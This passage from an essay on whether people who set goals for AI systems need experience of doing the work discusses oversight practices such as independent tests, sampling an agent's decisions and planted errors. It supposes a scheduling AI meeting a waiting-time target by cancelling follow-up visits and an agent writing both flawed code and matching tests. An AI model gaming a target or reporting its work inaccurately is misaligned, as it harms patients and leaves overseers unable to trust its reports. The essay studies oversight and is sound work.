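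AI can also make people's opinions less independent of one another. Yao reports an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI became far less effective than groups without it. A board whose ten members all consult the same system before a meeting may therefore be worse at spotting a bad goal than would be expected from its members' individual accuracy.

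Independent data avoid some of these problems. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the supervisor can verify, from soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. An agent's statement that its code works is soft information, while the result of a test the supervisor designed is much closer to hard information. One of Dhanorkar's developers would happily accept code without examining how it works, provided people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, and nobody reviews either, the code may pass only because the agent made the same mistake in both. Market prices gave Goldman Sachs's executives independent data of this kind before the financial crisis.

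Suppose the hospital director uses an AI system to schedule operations, and it reports that waiting times have fallen by a third. To find out whether anything else has suffered, she would learn more from appointment records that the system can't edit than from asking the system. The records might show that it had cancelled follow-up visits to free the surgeons. To check for this, she has to know that shortening queues can make follow-up care worse. She would not necessarily need to have worked on a ward to know that, because a second AI system could suggest it to her.

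A supervisor must also be able to act on what she learns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overseer needs to understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so. Without that control, people can be responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor who knows the options can always carry out the one she prefers. But if nobody on the hospital director's staff can still draw up a schedule and she has no other system to turn to, she may have to approve the AI's schedule even when she knows exactly what is wrong with it.

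## When a goal-setter can do without experience of execution

Like a hospital director who can't draw up a schedule without AI, almost every programmer depends on a machine. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. From the late 1950s, compilers gradually took over this work by translating more readable languages into machine code. Few programmers today could write a payroll system in machine code, yet they specify far more ambitious software than their predecessors did. Compilers don't seem to have made software worse, which suggests that losing touch with execution doesn't always damage people's ability to set goals.

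*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes computing as a "tower of abstractions" that rises from electrons through circuits and processor instructions to programming languages and the web. Each abstraction layer lets people use what lies below without knowing how it works, and everyone who works in computing is ignorant of most of the layers.

### Why an interface can be enough

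In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas explains how not knowing how work is carried out can be harmless. He asks how to divide a program among several people, using the example of a program that indexes lines of text. The program moves the first word of a line to the end, repeats this until every word has come first, and then sorts all the results. The line "set better goals" would also appear as "better goals set" and "goals set better".

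Most programmers would make reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing separate jobs. But then everyone has to know how the lines are laid out in memory. Parnas preferred to give each person a decision that might change later, and have them hide it from the others. One person decides how to store the lines, and the rest use fixed commands to ask for, for example, the third character of a word. He compared the two approaches by what people would have to rewrite when a decision changed.

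| Decision that changes | If each part is a step | If each part hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Whether to keep all lines in memory | Every part | Line storage |
| How to pack characters into memory | Every part | Line storage |
| Whether to store shifted lines or just an index of them | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| When to sort | Sorting and output | Sorting |

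This principle is known as information hiding. People who know only the commands for a part of a program have what they need to use it, and they can't come to depend on details that may change. Parnas also thought his version was easier to understand, but called this a subjective judgement. He defined a part of a program as an assignment of responsibility, so his argument applies to other kinds of divided work.

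Information hiding lets users do without experience of the work, but the people who design the interface still need it to guess which decisions will change. Parnas admitted getting this wrong when he specified the order of the shifted lines, which users didn't need to know and which ruled out some good designs.

It also works only if the parts affect each other weakly. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems have this property, which he called near-decomposability. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In his figures, heat flows 50 to 100 times more easily between neighbouring cubicles in the same room than between cubicles in different rooms. Each room reaches an even temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days. After those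 first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through totals or averages. Simon thought departments in an organisation were separated in much the same way, and noted the common belief that senior executives plan further ahead. If both are true, summaries are most reliable over the long periods that matter most to goal-setters.

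In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's article, Paul Cilliers calls this assumption "a little optimistic", because links between departments can have effects that are hard to predict. Suppose a hospital director sees that 40 of the 400 beds are empty and orders more operations. But all 12 intensive-care beds are full, so the surgeons have to cancel every operation whose patient would need one. The director needed to know that some operations depend on intensive-care beds, but she could have learned this without performing surgery.

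### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides the extreme case of trusting work without following it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of the main result.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous, reversible map connects them, and they are smoothly equivalent if some such map is smooth in both directions. The conjecture said that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. The model constructed a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

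OpenAI released 1,931 Lean files containing 327,902 lines, not all of which are used in the claimed disproof of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The statement being proved takes only a few lines, adapted from one in Mathlib, a shared Lean library. To find out whether the conjecture is false, a reader doesn't need to read the proof, only to trust that the statement and its definitions mean what they appear to mean and that the checker works. For proofs from an untrusted source, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends keeping the statement in a separate trusted file and running several independently written checkers.

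The same manual warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". For example, Lean also checked OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published version was narrower than the announcement had suggested. It concerns a fluid that starts at rest, and TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* adds that a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Someone who had heard only that the equations can break down might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had proved this for a fluid with no force acting on it.

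Knowing that a proof has been checked also isn't enough to decide what to investigate next. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had given two arguments and that Lean had checked only one. The other used a method Morrison had helped develop, so Morrison started a project to write that argument in Lean and invited other people to use their AIs to work on it. Machines may do much of that work, but someone who knew the field had to recognize that it was worth doing.

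The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, commenting on an earlier AI disproof, imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that said only "Cancer can be cured". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes his conclusion that "you want to learn something from the answer." A goal-setter who needs only a yes or no can rely on the checker, but one who has to choose the next question may need to understand the proof.

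### Leaky abstractions

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, the programmer Joel Spolsky (2002) doubted that people can ignore what lies below an interface for long, writing that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". In the database language SQL, for instance, people describe the data they want and the database determines how to find it. But two requests that mean the same thing can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, and someone has to look at how the database is searching to find out why. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning".

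*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls the law of leaky abstractions too dogmatic. Software for very large whole numbers, for example, gives the same answers however the processor multiplies. *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves* (2009) offers the more useful rule of learning about lower layers until the abstractions stop leaking. That could mean learning only one layer down.

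A slow database usually forces people to change their method and keep their goal. Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that became public in 2018, forced the makers of Google's Chrome browser to change a security goal. Chrome could run pages from different websites in one process, a running program with its own area of memory. It relied on software checks to stop one page from reading another's data. A typical attack works like this:

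1. A malicious page asks for item 5,000 in a list of ten, which a check should refuse.
2. To save time, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads whatever is at that position, perhaps one character of a password.
3. Still working ahead, it uses that character to choose which of 256 other items to load into its fast memory, the cache.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the chosen item stays in the cache.
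5. The page times how long it takes to read each of the 256 items. The fastest one reveals the character.

The processor gave correct results throughout. Mcilroy and colleagues explain that many internal states can correspond to the same official state of a program. A program that can measure time may tell these states apart, though the interface is supposed to hide the difference. They add that leading experts overlooked the problem for decades.

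Chrome's developers made its clocks less precise and changed how it generated machine code, but concluded that these measures could not solve the problem. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) assumes that a page can read everything in its own process. The new goal was therefore to keep other sites' sensitive data out of that process, although this used at least 10% more memory.

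A manager who knew only the processor's interface could not have anticipated this, but most people who knew how processors worked inside did not anticipate it either. Once specialists had found the leak, the manager could set a better goal without understanding caches, using one new fact, that a page can read anything in its process. She still needed specialists who looked below the interface, and she had to listen when they said the old goal could not be met.

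### Whether a good regulator needs a model

Some people think mathematics proves the worry is justified. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a theorem about anything that tries to keep a system under control. They argue that if nobody can control a hospital without a model of it, a director who loses her understanding of the hospital must also lose control of it.

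In the theorem, a system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and together they determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator sometimes heats a room to 20°C on cold days and sometimes leaves it at 10°C. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever temperature is already more common overall. So the best regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always picks the same one. Its action then depends only on the state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

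Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called Conant and Ashby's "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. Under their definition, a device that only copied its input would count as a model of a very complicated system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses a thermostat as its standard example, and a thermostat can work without representing how heat moves through a house. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator could be equally successful without being a model in their sense, though it would be unnecessarily complex.

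The theorem is even less informative about goal-setting, because it measures regulation by the entropy of outcomes, regardless of whether those outcomes are good. If every patient at a hospital waited exactly one year, the waiting times would have zero entropy, and the director would count as a perfect regulator.

Wentworth proved a more relevant result. His regulator receives some information and chooses what to store before it receives the problem it has to solve. Suppose any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one possible problem. Then a regulator that makes the best decisions while storing as little as possible must store exactly what the information implies about how likely each state of the system is. This is much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

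Suppose the director learns that one ward is short of nurses on Tuesdays and that another is cancelling follow-up appointments. She can forget about the appointments if her only decision will ever be whether to hire nurses, but she should remember both facts if she may face any question about the hospital next year. Goal-setters often don't know what they will have to decide next, so this is a better argument for broad understanding than the original theorem. But she needs to remember these facts only if she can't look them up later. Good records, or an AI system that can search them, could hold the model of the hospital for her if she knows what to ask.

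### Leaders who have done the work

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has found that organisations often do better under people who were good at the work. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she examined the chief executives of 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by other managers. In *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009), she followed British universities and found that their research improved more after they appointed accomplished scholars to lead them.

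Goodall found similar results in sport. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she analysed 15,000 professional basketball games in *Why do leaders matter?* (2011). Teams coached by former long-time star players finished about six places higher, in a league of 29, than teams whose coaches had never played at that level. In a study of six decades of Formula One, Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna found that former drivers made the most successful team leaders.

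Leaders were not assigned to organisations at random, so these figures may partly reflect who hires whom. A hospital with an excellent reputation may find it easier to recruit a distinguished doctor as chief executive, and the rankings relied partly on specialists' opinions. The university study is stronger because it examined what happened after the appointment, but a university that was already planning to improve its research might have looked for a scholar.

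Experience could also help leaders in ways that have little to do with choosing goals. A respected surgeon may attract better surgeons, and a former star may get players to listen more easily. Basketball coaches and racing teams already have a goal, which is to win. Bank boards do have to decide how much risk to take, and banks whose directors had more financial expertise tended to do worse during the 2008 crisis.

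Artz, Goodall and Oswald studied ordinary supervisors in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (2017), using survey data on about 35,000 American and British workers. One survey question was whether the boss could do the worker's job if necessary. A boss's competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they examined. Satisfaction also rose when a supervisor's competence did, even among workers who stayed in the same job. But workers who are happy for other reasons may rate their bosses more generously, and satisfied workers can still be pursuing a bad goal.

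The basketball result also suggests that people keep much of the benefit of doing the work after they stop. The coaches' success was linked to how well they had played about 20 years earlier. If experience caused that success, never having done the work is a bigger handicap than having stopped. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's joystick experiment, people who had controlled the system remained better at monitoring it.

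### When an abstraction is good enough

A goal-setter can most safely do without experience of execution when she can specify completely what she wants, easily check the result without relying on whoever produced it, and undo anything that goes wrong, and when the interface keeps behaving in the same way.

| | Compiler | Coding agent | Military campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Mostly, since the language defines what each program should do | Rarely, since most requests leave decisions open | No, since political aims resist exact definition |
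| Cheap independent checking | Yes, through tests and a great many other users | Sometimes, if someone else wrote good tests | Seldom, since reports come from the people under judgement |
| Stable interface | Usually for many years | Less so, since the underlying model may change within months | No, since the enemy adapts |
| Recoverable failure | Usually, before the program is in use | Often for code, but not for leaked data | Seldom, since nobody can bring back the dead |

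A compiler does well on all four, but it is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem, because programmers who use one still write out what the program should do, step by step. Someone who asks an agent for "a booking system for the clinic" leaves it to decide whether patients can cancel on the same day and what happens if two people choose the same appointment. Suppose a request leaves 20 such decisions open, and the agent has a 95% chance of making each one as the user would want. If the decisions are independent, it has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

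The right task can make an agent much more like a compiler. When Sumner had Claude translate Bun into another language, the old program was the specification, more than a million existing checks tested the result, and he could go back to the old version. Those conditions protected him better than reading every line would have. A team that asks an agent to invent a new product has no such specification, so it needs to understand enough to notice which decisions it has left open.

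A goal-setter may also find some parts of a goal easy to check and others impossible. A clinic manager can easily test whether two patients can book the same appointment, but she can't test in advance whether online booking will discourage older patients from seeing a doctor. Knowing the patients would help her predict that more than knowing how to program would.

A military commander can delegate some jobs without knowing how they are done, much as a programmer uses a compiler. He can order 10,000 shells for a depot by Friday and send someone to count them, even if he can't drive a supply train. Deciding whether to attack is different, because reports may arrive too late, as at Thiepval, or measure the wrong thing, as in Vietnam. For such decisions, he needs to understand conditions on the ground himself or have advisers who do and who can change his mind before the attack begins.

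## Practices that keep goal-setters in contact with execution

A commander who needs to understand conditions on the ground can go there or send someone trusted. Airlines, manufacturers and software developers use other practices to stay in contact with work that other people or machines now do. Some of these practices maintain the goal-setter's skills, some let the goal-setter see the work directly, and others require the goal-setter to demonstrate an understanding of it. Researchers have tested several of them, but mostly on people who monitor machines or make single decisions.

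### Taking back the controls

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators evidently wanted to, since managers at one automated plant she knew of had to be present at night to stop them from switching it to manual. Where manual control was impossible, she recommended simulators. A very crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general ways of solving problems. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice in their normal work.

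In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a brief return to manual work. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while watching for failures in an automatic system that handled the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone missed about half the failures or more. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring badly did this, and in a third, nobody did. Once the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

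This fits Kessel and Wickens's finding that people who have controlled a system become better at monitoring it. But ten minutes is little time to rebuild a lost skill, so the practice may mainly have restored people's attention. The experiment also involved only 90 minutes in the simulator, and it measured monitoring rather than goal-setting.

The timing of such practice also matters. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) reviews an experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which control switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but they worked harder and prioritized one part of the job. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues found that people controlled the car better when it handed them control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they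 had looked away from the road.

Another option is to always leave people part of the job. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people directed simulated air traffic. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using less automation resolved the conflict faster.

Hilburn, in *Dynamic decision aiding*, notes that the evidence for handing tasks back and forth generally comes from control and monitoring. A simulator for goal-setters would have to let the hospital director choose a target, then show her what happened to follow-up care over a simulated year. She could learn only about the side effects its designers already knew.

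### Manual flying

Airlines have the most experience with deliberate practice of this kind. Pilots use automation for an estimated 90% of flight time, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figure cited in the audit report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the aviation safety group for the Americas RASG-PA, reports flight data from three large airlines whose pilots flew manually for less than five minutes per flight on average.

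The FAA requires airline pilots to train in certain manual manoeuvres, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, a task that nearly all of Casner's pilots had handled badly. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also advises airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. It recommends that the captain decide case by case, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. It warns against blanket rules such as "never at night", and against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

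European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about manual flying. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that the FAA's later guidance allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, but itself asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

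Regular practice seems to maintain manual skill. RASG-PA describes a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. The pilots were not randomly assigned to short-haul or long-haul flying, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. RASG-PA also cites a thesis in which Puentes writes that pilots returning after a break can regain up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice.

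Pilots often don't use the opportunities they have to fly manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of about 20 airlines, in which respondents said pilots avoid manual flying for fear that flight-data monitoring will record a deviation. Less experienced pilots practise less, although they need it more. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate more variation in the data from crews who are practising.

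Manual flying policies may also concentrate on skills that matter less for planning. The pilots in Casner's study had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer than flying by hand. The FAA's 2017 advice lists several combinations of equipment for pilots to practise with, but none involves switching that computer off. Older rules took more account of the difference between manual and mental skills. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but they lose the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after six months.

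### Doctors working without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. A hospital could, for example, reserve some colonoscopy sessions for examinations without AI. Nobody seems to have run a trial of such sessions. The Polish and Japanese studies of doctors who alternated between working with and without AI produced conflicting results on whether unaided detection suffers.

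Unaided sessions would at least show a hospital whether its doctors were getting worse. To maintain their skill, doctors would probably also need to learn what they had missed, for example from a colleague's review of the video. In Volz's flight-planning experiment, students who kept calculating by hand but never heard whether they were right still got worse. These sessions train execution, so a department that also wanted practice in setting goals could have doctors decide which patients should have a colonoscopy, then compare their choices with what happened to those patients.

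### Going to see the work

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld argues that reports lose detail as they pass up a chain of command. A commander therefore also needs what van Creveld calls a "directed telescope", a way to look at any part of his forces whenever he chooses. It often consists of trusted officers who visit units and report directly to the commander. Napoleon sent senior officers on important missions and junior ones to answer narrower questions. In the Second World War, Field Marshal Montgomery sent young liaison officers to the front and heard their reports in the evening.

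In his review of the practice, *The Directed Telescope* (1991), US Army officer Gary Griffin warns that subordinates may regard such officers as spies. The German division commander Otto von Moser made much the same complaint in the First World War. Commanders can also be tempted to interfere in what they see. Van Creveld describes American company commanders in Vietnam who had to fight while several levels of superiors circled overhead in helicopters, each giving advice or asking for information.

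Directed telescopes inform goal-setting because a commander can use what he learns from them to change the plan. The evidence for them is historical and comes largely from successful commanders, who may have won for other reasons.

Toyota expects managers and engineers to go and see problems firsthand, a principle it calls *genchi genbutsu*. In *The Toyota Way* (2004), the engineering professor Jeffrey Liker describes how Yuji Yokoya, the chief engineer for a new version of the Sienna minivan, drove through every US state, every Canadian province and Mexico. He noticed how crosswinds pushed the car about and how much Americans ate and drank while driving, and he changed the design in response. Yokoya was setting goals by deciding what the car should be like, and he learned what it needed by using the product, without working on the assembly line.

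*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Anita Tucker and Sara Singer, 2015) reports a randomised trial in American hospitals. For 18 months, senior managers observed front-line work, asked staff for ideas and helped to resolve the problems they found. On average, performance got worse across the 56 work areas in the programme. Areas did better if they started with problems that were easy to solve, or if a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. Tucker and Singer concluded that the managers' presence did not help unless it led to action. The trial measured whether hospitals improved, not whether the managers set better goals afterwards.

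Visits can also mislead. Suppose the hospital director announces a visit to a ward. The ward's manager borrows two nurses from another ward, and the director sees staff coping easily. She leaves more confident in a target the ward can't meet on an ordinary day. She could reduce this risk by arriving unannounced, or by following one patient from referral to discharge. Neither would have helped McNamara much, because wherever he went, his officers told him what they thought he wanted to hear.

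### Making part of what one buys

A company can keep some production in-house and buy the rest. Toyota bought most of its electronics from its affiliate Denso, but began making some of its own at the end of the 1980s. Christina Ahmadjian and James Lincoln, in *Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning* (2001), explain this partly as an effort to learn about a technology that was becoming central to cars. Fiat similarly took back the design of key systems for selected models. Making some of its own parts gives a company a way to judge a supplier's prices and claims, and gives its engineers the kind of experience that Hart-Smith thought they needed to write specifications.

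Restaurant chains often run some restaurants themselves and franchise others. Jeffrey Bradach studied five chains in *Using the Plural Form in the Management of Restaurant Chains* (1997). Headquarters could try out ideas in its own restaurants before asking franchisees to adopt them, and could judge each group's results against the other's. This mix gave headquarters direct experience of execution while leaving franchisees free to suggest ideas.

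There is some evidence that combining in-house production with outsourcing leads to better products. Frank Rothaermel, Michael Hitt and Lloyd Jobe examined more than 3,500 product introductions in the microcomputer industry in *Balancing Vertical Integration and Strategic Outsourcing* (2006). Companies that did both tended to have a wider range of products and more success with new ones. This is relevant to goal-setting because choosing products is a way of setting goals. But better-run companies may have been more able to manage both arrangements, which could also explain their success.

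Making a small share of parts in-house can add little to the total cost. Suppose a company buys 100,000 parts a year at $90 each, for $9 million. Making a tenth of them in its own small workshop at $120 each would raise the total by about 3%, to $9.3 million. One bad specification could easily cost more than that. But the accounts show the extra $300,000 every year and don't show the mistakes the workshop prevented.

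Keeping some work in-house helps only if the people who write the specifications learn from it. Fiat's research centres had plenty of expertise that its project engineers lacked. Nuclear operators, who have a duty to be intelligent customers, also need to get such knowledge to the people who deal with contractors.

### Explaining the work

Software developers have proposed ways to keep up with code that agents write. Willison recommends asking for interactive explanations when the details matter. He also passes on Nathan Baschez's suggestion that an agent write two versions of its plan, a technical one for itself and an essay to help the developer understand it. Mario Zechner, who created a framework for building agents, suggests limiting the code an agent writes each day to what a person can review, and writing the overall design by hand. Willison doubts that writing by hand is the best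 answer.

Willison also quotes the designer and programmer Geoffrey Litt, who thinks developers should understand code well enough to help decide what to do next. Litt argues that people need "a rich set of concepts" to think creatively about a project. This standard bases how much developers should understand on what they need to set goals, but nobody has tested whether developers who meet it choose better features.

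A team could also require developers to pass a short quiz on a change before adding it to the program. Taking a quiz can improve people's memory as well as test it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage once and then try to recall it three times. A week later, these students remembered 61% of it, compared with 40% for students who had read it four times. The study used short passages and tested memory, so it is only indirect evidence about code. The questions would also have to suit the purpose, since "What does this function return?" tests knowledge of execution, while "Which customers would lose something if we removed this limit?" is closer to goal-setting.

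STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027, requiring an author of each paper to explain the work on video. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit no more than five papers, and submissions are public under their names.

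The committee describes the rules as experimental, and it is too early to know whether they work. An author could read out an AI-written explanation, though a poor understanding might still show. The video also concerns a result that already exists. Someone who can explain a proof is more likely to see which question to ask next, but the rule does not test whether they can see it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

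In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they see an AI's answer. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. One design made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only if they asked for it, and a third made them wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, compared with immediately showing the suggestion and an explanation. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least.

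Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's finding were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a finding first did not make them take longer overall, so this practice may be less of a burden than it sounds.

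Neither study tested whether people learned anything, but Gajos and Lena Mamykina did in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), using similar decisions about food in three experiments.

| What people saw | Better decisions than without AI? | Did they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation and explanation, before choosing | Yes | No |
| The same, after making a first choice | Yes | No |
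| AI's explanation only, with no recommendation | Yes | Yes |

Forcing people to decide first may therefore improve a decision without maintaining their knowledge. They learned when they had to work out the answer from the explanation themselves. Similarly, the engineers who used AI to understand unfamiliar code learned more than those who had it write all the code.

A hospital director could set goals the same way. She would ask her AI system how operating time, staffing and follow-up care affect one another, but not which target to choose. She would then write down a target, what she expected to happen, and what would convince her that she was wrong, and compare her forecast with the results six months later. This would give her practice in setting goals, though managers who know they will be held accountable may do some of it anyway. No one seems to have tested this approach on people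 who direct AI systems.

### Giving people work that a machine could do

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that an AI system that divides up work should perhaps "occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, so that they keep their skills. They also want experts to give detailed reasons for their judgements, or to describe in advance how a plan might fail.

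For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system track what each person can do and assign tasks slightly beyond it. AI would begin by providing templates and doing part of the work, then withdraw this help as the person improved. They prefer this to having juniors watch AI work, and Kessel and Wickens's findings on monitors support that preference. The proposal aims to develop strategic judgement as well as technical skill, so it addresses never-skilling among future goal-setters, but they have not tested it. A system that assigned only well-defined tasks would teach juniors to execute but give them little experience of deciding which tasks were worth doing.

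Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations move people between assisted and unassisted work, enforce breaks, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. They add that people who benefit from an AI system's output should not approve it. Most of these ideas draw on research in other settings, and nobody has tested the whole set on people who supervise agents.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A few planted errors might avoid that loss of trust, particularly if the supervisor was told afterwards which errors were planted. Planted errors normally test monitoring, but they could also test judgement about goals. For example, a hospital could give its director a plan that met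 the waiting-time target by cancelling follow-up appointments, and see whether the director objected.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how people review AI's work is a form of surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. Some pilots avoid manual flying because of flight-data monitoring. Similarly, a supervisor who fears a bad score may stop doing the unaided work that would improve her skills.

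### Competition on cost

Reserving work for people looks more expensive as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks that AI can do for $2 each, and gives 20 of them to people at $100 each. Its bill about doubles, from $2,000 to $3,960. If the price of AI then falls to 50 cents a task, the same policy raises the bill about fivefold, from $500 to $2,490. The added cost barely changes, from $1,960 to $1,990, but a competitor that skips the practice now has a much larger relative advantage.

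Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push AI agents to skip expensive safety checks, and propose mandatory minimum checks. The same reasoning applies to practice. The FAA requires all US airlines to provide manual training, so none gains by leaving it out. It only recommends manual flying on ordinary flights, so an airline can drop it. STOC's video rule likewise applies to all authors. A rule doesn't remove the cost, though, and companies in countries without it could still undercut those that comply.

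People are more likely to follow a practice without a rule if it takes little time or brings benefits that justify the effort. The radiologists in Fogliato's study lost no time by deciding first, and Toyota expects to sell more cars if its engineers know how customers use them. The hospital director's written forecast would take an hour or two every six months.

### When machines act faster than people can follow

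Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if it decides faster and considers more factors than they can. If people must monitor the details, the computer has to work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Zechner's daily limit on code would apply this principle to software, but it would have ruled out Sumner's rapid translation of Bun.

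Stopping an agent only before consequential actions takes less effort, but people who are asked for approval too often may give it without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to require more of its supervisor when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and otherwise to let work proceed. This depends on the system identifying the important decisions, and a scheduling system might fail to flag one, such as cancelling a follow-up appointment.

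A supervisor can also examine a random sample of decisions afterwards. If one decision in 100 is flawed, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the system made 100,000 or 100 million decisions. If only one in 10,000 is flawed, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling therefore detects common faults but usually misses rare disasters. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, which would serve as a kind of directed telescope.

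Fast machines may disrupt practices aimed at goal-setting less than those aimed at monitoring, because people usually change goals more slowly than machines act. If the hospital director reviews her target every three months, she has time to visit wards, read a sample of cases and write down a forecast, however quickly the AI system schedules operations. She would lose that time if she let the system revise its own priorities every hour.
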